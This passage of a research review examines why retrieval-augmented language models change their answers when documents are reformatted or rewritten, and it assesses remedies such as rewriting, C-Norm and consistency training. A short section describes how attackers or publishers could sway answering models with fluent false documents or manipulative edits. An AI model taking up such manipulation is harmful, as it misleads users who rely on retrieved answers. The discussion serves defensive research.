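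A model may also read text more accurately when the text resembles its training data. Llama-3.1-70B wrote most of the rewrites, and its style may suit a smaller Llama model. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.9 points with its own rewrites. But Mistral's rose by only 0.3 points with its own, which is well within chance, so familiar wording is not enough on its own to improve accuracy.

Jung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to make evidence more familiar on purpose. One model summarizes the retrieved documents, while the reader model sees only the question and proposes background text from memory. The method chooses each token of the summary by maximizing a weighted score:

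score = α log p(reader) + (1 − α) log p(summarizer)

Suppose the summarizer gives "physician" a probability of 0.5 and "doctor" 0.4, while the reader gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With α = 0.5, the method chooses "doctor" because 0.4 × 0.6 is larger than 0.5 × 0.1.

With Llama-3-8B as the reader, accuracy on HotpotQA was 30.1 percent with an ordinary summary (α = 0), 33.0 percent when the summary and the reader's memory had equal weight, and 22.7 percent when the text came only from the reader's memory (α = 1). Up to equal weights, accuracy rose as the text became more predictable to the reader. But the reader can also contribute facts. On MuSiQue, the method scored 10.8 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when the reader received only the directly relevant evidence. Added knowledge probably explains part of the gain, so the experiment can't separate out the effect of familiarity.

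A change can also help by making the model more willing to answer. This fits Llama's gain from Markdown, because its accuracy with noise documents rose too. If Markdown makes Llama answer from memory more often, that is a drawback in systems that need the model to decline when the documents lack an answer. SURE can't fully measure this problem, because replacing "NO-RES" with a wrong answer leaves the correctness score unchanged.

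The complex rewrite may have helped because the rewriting model added or clarified content. For example, it could replace "he" with a name, and the result might still pass the entailment check as a paraphrase. Willingness to answer does not explain the improvement, since Llama's accuracy with noise documents fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.7 percent.

Wording and content are hard to separate in such cases. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) classifies the edits publishers make to influence AI systems, and it allows one edit to belong to several categories. Making a sentence sound more confident changes its surface form, and if the new sentence also makes a stronger claim, the edit changes its information content too.

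SURE's filters also make rewriting look more helpful than it would be in practice, because they remove rewrites that lost the answer string. More golden pairs than noise pairs dropped out, which suggests that this removed about 4 percent of otherwise acceptable golden pairs for Mistral. Some of those rewrites were probably harmless, but a developer who doesn't know the answer can't filter out the harmful ones, which could cancel a gain of one or two points.

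### Rewriting documents on purpose

Despite these risks, rewriting can raise accuracy by more than SURE's paraphrases did. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Documents to Questions*, developed QREAM, a system that rewrites retrieved passages as background material for the user's question. A model first produces several rewrites, guided by example texts about unrelated questions. The researchers discard any rewrite that does not lead the reader to the correct answer and score the rest:

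quality = ½ (answer overlap + share of supported facts)

Answer overlap measures how closely the reader's answer matches the correct one. The second term is the share of facts in the rewrite that the original passages support. The best rewrites then serve as training examples for a one-billion-parameter model that does the rewriting in the finished system.

Average accuracy across four question sets rose from 40.6 to 45.6 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 40.8 to 44.9 percent for Mistral-7B. GPT-5 mini also improved, from 43.8 to 46.6 percent on Natural Questions and from 40.8 to 45.4 percent on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the extra step increased the average time per question only from 0.16 to 0.18 seconds.

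Style probably does not account for all of this. QREAM receives the question and combines five passages into one text, so it can drop irrelevant material and put related facts together. Llama's accuracy rose by about 8 points on each of the two sets that require facts from several documents, but by only 2 points on Natural Questions and 1 on TriviaQA. *Relevance to Utility* (2025) warns that existing rewriting methods may help when the answer can be copied from a document but fail when it requires reasoning. Li and colleagues' larger gains on multi-step questions suggest that this limit does not apply to every rewriter.

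Rewriting can also do harm. When Li and colleagues removed the example texts and just instructed a model to rewrite the passages, accuracy fell below that of the unedited documents. Even with the full QREAM system, the original passages did not support 9.2 percent of the facts in the rewrites, compared with 33.7 percent for documents that a model wrote without retrieved evidence. QREAM is therefore much safer than free generation, but it still introduces explicit noise as it removes the implicit kind.

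### Exploiting the sensitivity or removing it

The argument for using a helpful feature is that users want correct answers more than consistent ones. A developer whose tests on suitable questions show that Llama answers more accurately with Markdown has good reason to use it, even if no one knows why it helps.

But a format change that corrects an answer still reveals a weakness. Llama answered 61.6 percent of the known-question pairs correctly in both plain text and Markdown, 67.0 percent in Markdown, and 69.4 percent in at least one of the two. Some of the gap between the first and last figures is chance, but the rest consists of answers that the model could find in one format and missed in the other. An ideal model would find the answer in either format, so making a model's responses more consistent is an improvement only if they become correct in both.

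The security objection is stronger when someone else controls the feature. Li and colleagues gave reader models a correct retrieved passage and a conflicting false one that a model had written for the question. Llama-3-8B answered 19.4 percent of these Natural Questions cases correctly when the correct passage was unedited, and 77.4 percent after QREAM had rewritten it. The researchers present this rewriting as a way to counter the reader model's bias towards fluent, question-focused text. The result also shows how much an attacker could gain by writing a false document in that style when the true one is unedited.

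Ordinary stylistic edits seem to give publishers much less influence. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used over 1,900 queries to test edits such as a more authoritative tone, better fluency, and added statistics or references. Most had little effect on how early the answer cited the edited page. Moving a page higher in the list of documents given to the model worked much better. Gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the same method, since one page can move up the citation order only if another moves down.

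These results cover only citation order. They don't show whether a false claim changes the answer, and they exclude hidden instructions and other deliberate attacks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), a paper on defending AI search, cites evidence that retrieval removes traditional search spam but that manipulation aimed at the answering model still works.

Whether to exploit a preference should therefore depend on who controls the feature. If a developer converts every document to Markdown, no publisher gains an advantage by using Markdown. Rewriting every document would also reduce differences in style, but it could make a clumsy false claim as fluent as a true one. Li and colleagues' conflict test does not show whether this would help, because they rewrote only the correct passage. In a fairer test, both passages would be rewritten without the rewriter being told which was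 correct, and some of the false passages would be badly written to begin with.

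## Why surface form changes the answer, and what reduces the effect

Researchers have tried to reduce the effect by rewriting documents or converting them to one format before the reader model receives them. They have also tried changing the reader itself, by having it reason before it answers or by training it to give the same answer to every version of a document. Choosing between these remedies is harder because researchers can only partly explain what causes the sensitivity.

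### Attention to the answer

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reader's attention. They measured the average attention weight from the last token of the question to the tokens of the correct answer in the document, once with the original document and once with the altered copy. The size of the shift is

ΔA = |A(original) − A(altered)|

The sample contains 50 cases each of stable answers, wins and losses from SIG_Wiki, the small set of hard pairs. The table shows the averages in units of 0.0001. The last column is the average shift divided by the average original weight.

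| Group | Original document | Altered document | Average shift | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 4.03 | 3.82 | 0.652 | 16% |
| Wins | 4.65 | 4.79 | 0.994 | 21% |
| Losses | 5.13 | 4.84 | 1.15 | 22% |

Attention shifted more when the answer flipped than when it stayed the same, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.046). The absolute shift was 76 percent larger in losses than in stable cases. But losses also started with more attention on the answer, and relative to that starting level the gap was smaller, with a shift of 22 percent in losses and 16 percent in stable cases.

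The direction of the shift in attention explains even less. Yang and colleagues point out that attention to the answer fell by an average of 5.7 percent in the losses. But it also fell by 5.2 percent in the stable cases. With the altered documents, the answer received slightly more attention in the losses, which the reader got wrong, than in the wins, which it got right.

The type of surface change could explain the association. When Llama answered the SIG_Wiki pairs again, about 64 percent of the stable pairs were metadata pairs, compared with about 3 percent of the flips. Adding a line of metadata probably shifts attention less than rewriting a whole passage. If the sampled cases had a similar mix, the stable group would show smaller attention shifts even if attention did not affect the answer.

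Even a clearer association between attention weights and answers would not establish what causes the answers to change. A rewrite might change how the model interprets the passage, and that could change both the attention weights and the answer.

### Intervening inside the model

A causal test has to change the attention directly. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a study of how persuasive text changes a model's answers, describes one. The researchers copied internal activity from a run on one version of a prompt into a run on another, which affected the answer. They then copied only the resulting attention patterns in a few selected attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer) to test whether the patterns alone could reproduce the effect. Finally, they copied the activity again but held those patterns fixed to see whether the effect disappeared. They conclude that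 the patterns transmit the effect.

A similar test for SURE could copy attention patterns from the JSON run of the indium question into the YAML run and check whether the answer changes from 59 to 49. The researchers would first have to match up the tokens, because the two prompts differ in length.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SURE, used this kind of intervention to study the wording of instructions. They found attention heads whose output, translated back into words, describes the task. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to name a country's capital, the output of one such head corresponds to words like "cities". On average, 73 percent of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

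The heads were more active with prompts that led to correct answers. When the researchers copied the average activity from successful prompts into failed ones and amplified it, some then produced correct answers. So a weak internal signal of the task is one cause of failure.

The instruction never changes in SURE, so differences in its wording can't explain the flips. A document might still weaken the signal, for instance if HTML tags made the model treat the prompt partly as code to continue. This is only a guess, but the same method could test it.

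Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a more general reason to expect sensitivity. They treat the model as a mathematical function and estimate how far the log-probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. In simplified form, the limit is approximately

|log p(x′) − log p(x)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

where x and x′ are the model's numerical representations of the two prompts, and the gradient measures how steeply the log-probability changes. Two prompts can mean the same to a person without either factor being small. If a model gives 49 a probability of 0.51 and 59 a probability of 0.49, the log-probabilities differ by only 0.04, so a tiny change can reverse their order.

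The limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically affects the model's scores for the next token more than the question does. But the approximation is reliable only for small differences, and a rewritten passage probably differs too much from the original.

The effect of rewriting passages has a simpler possible explanation. Ross and colleagues argue that an effect credited to how a text was transformed may come from how often the transformation keeps the answer. Once they accounted for this, their reader models showed no preference for text written by a language model, even one from their own family. SURE's filters remove most passages that lost the answer string, but some of the remaining rewrites may still state the answer less clearly. This explanation can't account for the effect of HTML,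 which leaves every word in place.

### Hyphens and ampersands

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied the effect of format on a task where the text has no meaning. The model receives a list of paired random strings, called keys and values, and has to return the value for a given key. The researchers wrote the strings in three ways: as standard identifiers with hyphens (such as 550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000), without hyphens, and with ampersands instead of hyphens. They used 500 test cases and moved the target pair through every position in the list.

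Replacing the hyphens with ampersands cut the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 81.0 to 10.2 percent. Some of this drop may come from errors in copying the value rather than in finding it, because the model also had to reproduce the unusual string. If it found the right value but wrote it with hyphens, a strict comparison would count the answer as wrong.

No format was best for every model. The two LLaMA-2 models did best without separators. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with hyphens on lists of 40 short items, but on lists of 10 longer items it scored 94.9 percent without separators and 85.4 percent with hyphens.

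Chen and colleagues tested three possible explanations, beginning with tokenization. Qwen's tokenizer produces more tokens with some separators than with others, and accuracy fell as the token count rose (correlation −0.82). This fits SURE's preliminary comparison, in which token count differed most between the most and least helpful passages. But the evidence is thin, because if the correlation rests only on the five separators that the paper names, one this strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time.

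Token count also doesn't explain why LLaMA-2's accuracy varied with the separator, because its tokenizer produces the same number of tokens whichever separator the text contains.

The second explanation is attention. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the final token paid to the rest of the prompt in the model's last layer. In Qwen, attention was concentrated on the beginning and end of the list when strings had no separators, and was more even when they had hyphens. LLaMA-2-7B showed the opposite pattern. Each model did better with the format that spread its attention more evenly, at least with short items. But they compared only two models and two formats, and did not test whether changing the attention would change accuracy.

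Finally, the researchers tested whether models better handle words that were common in their training data. If so, rewriting passages with those words should help, and rewriting them with rare words should hurt. The test used Stanford-Alpaca-7B, an early chat model whose fine-tuning data is public, and 100 NQ-Open questions with six documents each. The researchers had a model replace as many words as possible with tokens from a permitted list.

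| Permitted tokens | Most frequent | Least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| 5 percent | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| 1 percent | 50.5 | 50.2 |

Accuracy was 53.8 percent with the original passages and slightly lower with every rewrite, whether it used common or rare words. Chen and colleagues conclude that token frequency alone does not explain the sensitivity. But the test could easily have missed a real effect, because restricting a passage's vocabulary also damages its meaning. Fine-tuning data is also only a small part of what a model learns from, so a token that is rare there may have been common in pretraining.

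### Contextual normalization

Chen and colleagues used the attention finding to develop a remedy called contextual normalization (C-Norm). It chooses a separator for each model and replaces spaces in the retrieved documents with it. With a hyphen, a sentence about indium would become "Manufacturers-now-use-it-in-touchscreens." In the main experiment, C-Norm altered half of the sentences this way. It requires no training, but the developer needs access to the model's attention weights.

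To choose the separator, C-Norm runs a few sample prompts with each candidate and calculates an Attention Balance Score. For a prompt of T tokens, where aₜ is the attention from the final token to token t, the formulas are

μ = Σₜ [(t − 1) / (T − 1)] × aₜ / Σⱼ aⱼ

score = 1 − 2 × |μ − 0.5|

The first formula gives the average position of the attention, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. The score is highest when this average falls in the middle.

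Suppose a prompt has five tokens, at positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If each receives 20 percent of the attention, μ is 0.5 and the score is 1. If the first token receives 60 percent and the others 10 percent each, μ is 0.25 and the score is 0.5. But if the first and last tokens receive 50 percent each, μ is again 0.5 and the score 1, even though the middle tokens receive no attention.

The score therefore doesn't separate even attention from attention concentrated at both ends. This is a serious flaw because C-Norm is meant to correct models' neglect of the middle of a long prompt. Qwen's attention to strings without separators peaks at the beginning and end, so it could score very well.

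C-Norm nevertheless improved accuracy on 500 NQ-Open questions for all four models tested. Each prompt contained one golden document and nine distractors, and the researchers averaged the results over ten positions of the golden document. The largest gain was nearly 30 percent, for LLaMA-2-7B. To show that the gains came from using the score, the researchers would have to compare the chosen separator with one picked at random.

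The results are much weaker on LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. The table shows accuracy in percent with either the document supplied directly or four retrieved passages.

| Model and material | Original text | With C-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, document | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, retrieved passages | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, document | 23.7 | 24.7 |
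| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, retrieved passages | 25.6 | 26.2 |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. None of these results is clearly better than that. The largest gain is one point, or about five questions. The documents run from 8,000 to over 2 million words, but the researchers limited prompts to 4,000 tokens, so the prompts left out most of the text.

All four models are also small and old. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the Qwen models have only 1.5 billion parameters. The chosen separator was different for each model, such as a full stop for LLaMA-2-7B and an ampersand for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it could change with context length. A developer would have to repeat the selection for each model and setting, and the resulting documents would be harder for people to check. Developers have little reason to do this with a current model unless a test on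 their own questions shows a clear gain.

### Reasoning before answering

A document's surface form might affect a model's answer less if the model works through the document step by step. Yang and colleagues tested this on SIG_Wiki by applying Chain-of-Note to Qwen2.5-72B. In this method, developed for explicit noise, the model writes notes on the retrieved text before answering. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. The table shows the robustness rates in percent.

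| Type of change | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with Chain-of-Note | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 78.5 | 74.0 | 96.5 | 84.5 |
| Source | 76.0 | 81.7 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Logic | 88.6 | 66.7 | 95.6 | 83.3 |
| Format | 92.5 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Metadata | 95.0 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 |

Chain-of-Note lowered robustness on four of the five types and raised it on source. DeepSeek-R1 was less robust than DeepSeek-V3 on all five.

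Longer outputs may be part of the reason. Each additional token of notes or reasoning is another chance for the output to differ, and an early difference can change the reasoning that follows. Some of the extra flips could therefore occur even if the model received the same document twice, but we can't tell how many without repeat runs.

The largest drop in both comparisons was for changes to sentence order. This may partly reflect careful reading, because a model that reasons about the word "they" in the reversed indium passage is more likely to name the manufacturers. SURE would count that changed answer as a loss.

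Reasoning could also make a model more accurate but less robust. If the model answers two versions of the same input wrongly and reasoning corrects only one answer, accuracy rises, but whether the model is right now depends on the version. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy for these tests, so this remains a possibility.

They conclude that reasoning techniques of this kind can't effectively improve robustness to spurious features. Two comparisons are limited evidence for such a general claim, and newer reasoning models may behave differently. But Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, found a similar pattern when they reworded questions and kept the documents fixed. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first made its answers agree less often on five of six question sets. On TriviaQA, agreement fell from 88.5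 to 85.0 percent.

### Training on altered documents

Yang and colleagues had much more success with training. They collected questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with one version of a golden document and incorrectly with the other. Each case included the question, both answers and both versions of the document.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given answer. Each case yields two training examples, one per version of the document, with the same correct answer. For the indium question, the model would learn to answer 49 whether the passage is in JSON or YAML.

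The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one answer to another. For both versions of the indium passage, 49 would be the preferred answer and 59 the rejected one. DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(right) / π₀(right)) − log(π(wrong) / π₀(wrong))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of 49 and halves that of 59, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

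Each method made two passes through more than 30,000 examples. The table shows robustness rates in percent on SIG_Wiki and on SIG_Trivial, the set built from open-web pages.

| Test set and training | Style | Source | Logic | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG_Wiki, original model | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| SIG_Wiki, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SIG_Wiki, DPO | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
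| SIG_Trivial, original model | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, fine-tuned | 88.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, DPO | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |

The gains on SIG_Wiki are very large, but the training and test questions probably overlap. Yang and colleagues do not describe separating them, and the whole Wikipedia set contains only 1,000 questions. The published rates and counts imply that Llama flipped on about 19,700 pairs with golden documents, enough for about 39,500 training examples. A training set of over 30,000 would use at least three quarters of those. Even if the researchers left out the exact pairs in SIG_Wiki, the model almost certainly saw many of the same questions with other passages, unless the training data came from additional questions that the paper does not mention.

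A model that learned in training that the answer to the indium question is 49 can give that answer whatever the document looks like. It would then be perfectly robust on that question without having become any better at reading YAML.

SIG_Trivial is a fairer test because its questions come from another collection. With 100 pairs for each of the 15 conditions, the rates correspond to about 108 flips for the original model, 74 after fine-tuning and 55 after DPO. DPO roughly halved the flips, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. However, the surface changes were the same as in training, so the result doesn't show that the model would be more consistent under typos or other changes absent from training.

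The published results also lack a control model trained on the same questions with only the original documents. That training alone might have made the model better at the task in general, and so more stable. Comparing the two models would show how much the altered copies contributed.

Yang and colleagues report no accuracy after training either, so some of the stable pairs could be wrong both times. Training on correct answers should normally make this rarer, but may not always do so. When Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers to reworded TriviaQA questions, the similarity in wording between its answers based on the same documents rose from 67.3 to 77.8 percent, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 56 to 24 percent.

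Training only on documents that contain the answer creates another risk, because "NO-RES" was never the correct reply. Where the wrong answer in a case was "NO-RES", DPO would train the model against giving that reply. This would fix the unnecessary refusals that HTML seems to cause, but it could also make the model guess when a document lacks the answer. Most retrieved documents do lack it, so the trained model needs testing on noise documents and on golden documents with the answer changed, such as an indium passage that gives 50.

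### Rewarding agreement

Hamman and colleagues' method, Con-RAG, trains the reader to give similar answers when a question is reworded. It does not address altered documents. For each question, a language model writes several paraphrases, and the reader generates several answers to each. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases.

Suppose the reader gives two answers to one version of the indium question, 49 and 59. It answers 49 three times and 59 once to the other versions. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the reward is 3/4 for 49 and 1/4 for 59, so training makes 49 more likely. But if most of the other answers had been 59, the same rule would have made the wrong answer, 59, more likely.

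For questions with short answers, the researchers therefore added a second reward for matching the correct answer. For questions with longer answers, they rewarded only agreement. A model could then earn a high reward by giving the same vague reply to everything, so they also added a small penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Accuracy is the share of exact matches for the first four sets and the share of answers a model judge marked correct for the last two. Agreement is a model judge's estimate of how often answers to different paraphrases convey the same information.

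| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 77 | 77.8 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 45 | 62.5 | 73.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8 | 23 | 48.2 | 72.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28 | 39 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 74 | 78 | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 61 | 59 | 53.2 | 59.3 |

Agreement rose on every set, and accuracy rose on all but one. The accuracies are whole numbers, which suggests test sets of about 100 questions. If so, the gain on TriviaQA would be significant even if every answer had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the changes on the last two sets could easily be due to chance. For long answers, rewarding agreement did not clearly harm accuracy.

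In an experiment with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, exact matches on TriviaQA reached 54.0 percent with only the accuracy reward, 51.5 percent with only the agreement reward and 60.0 percent with both. Agreement was also highest with both. The agreement reward therefore seems to provide a benefit beyond training on correct answers alone.

This training exposes the reader to some variation in documents, because different paraphrases of a question often retrieve different ones. On TriviaQA, two paraphrases shared on average only about a third of the documents that either retrieved. But those documents differ in content as well as form. Training could target surface form by rewarding agreement between answers based on HTML, JSON and plain-text versions of the same document, but Hamman and colleagues did not test this.

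### Training for document order

Few of the newer training methods address the form of documents. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reader models to cope with irrelevant documents, which are explicit noise. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) varies the format of the question, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one.

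*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SURE's problem, though it studies the order of the retrieved documents, which SURE does not test. The researchers ran the reader on all 120 orders of five documents and compared its internal states just before it began to answer. The states that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but formed separate groups in the later ones.

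The researchers interpret this grouping as a sign that different orders lead the model to reason differently. It is weak evidence for that. The model computes its answer from the last layer, so states that lead to different answers have to separate by then. The grouping is more useful as a shortcut for training, where the researchers generate one answer per group instead of one for each of the 120 orders.

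They then apply DPO to three kinds of questions. If the reader is right with some document orders and wrong with others, the preferred answer is its most common correct one. If it is always wrong although a document contains the answer, the preferred answer is the correct one. If it is always wrong and no document contains the answer, the preferred reply is "I don't know". This last group teaches the reader when to decline, which SURE's training examples do not.

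Unlike SURE's training experiment, this one reports accuracy. Across three question sets and two retrievers, average accuracy rose from 45.7 percent to between 52.3 and 52.9 percent for Llama-3-8B, depending on how the researchers generated the training answers. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 48.1 percent to between 50.3 and 51.1 percent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 42.1 percent for Llama-3-8B and 41.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Some of the gains may not come from stability across orders, because the training also teaches the reader correct answers to questions it always got wrong. But the gains make it less likely that a reader must lose accuracy to become more consistent.
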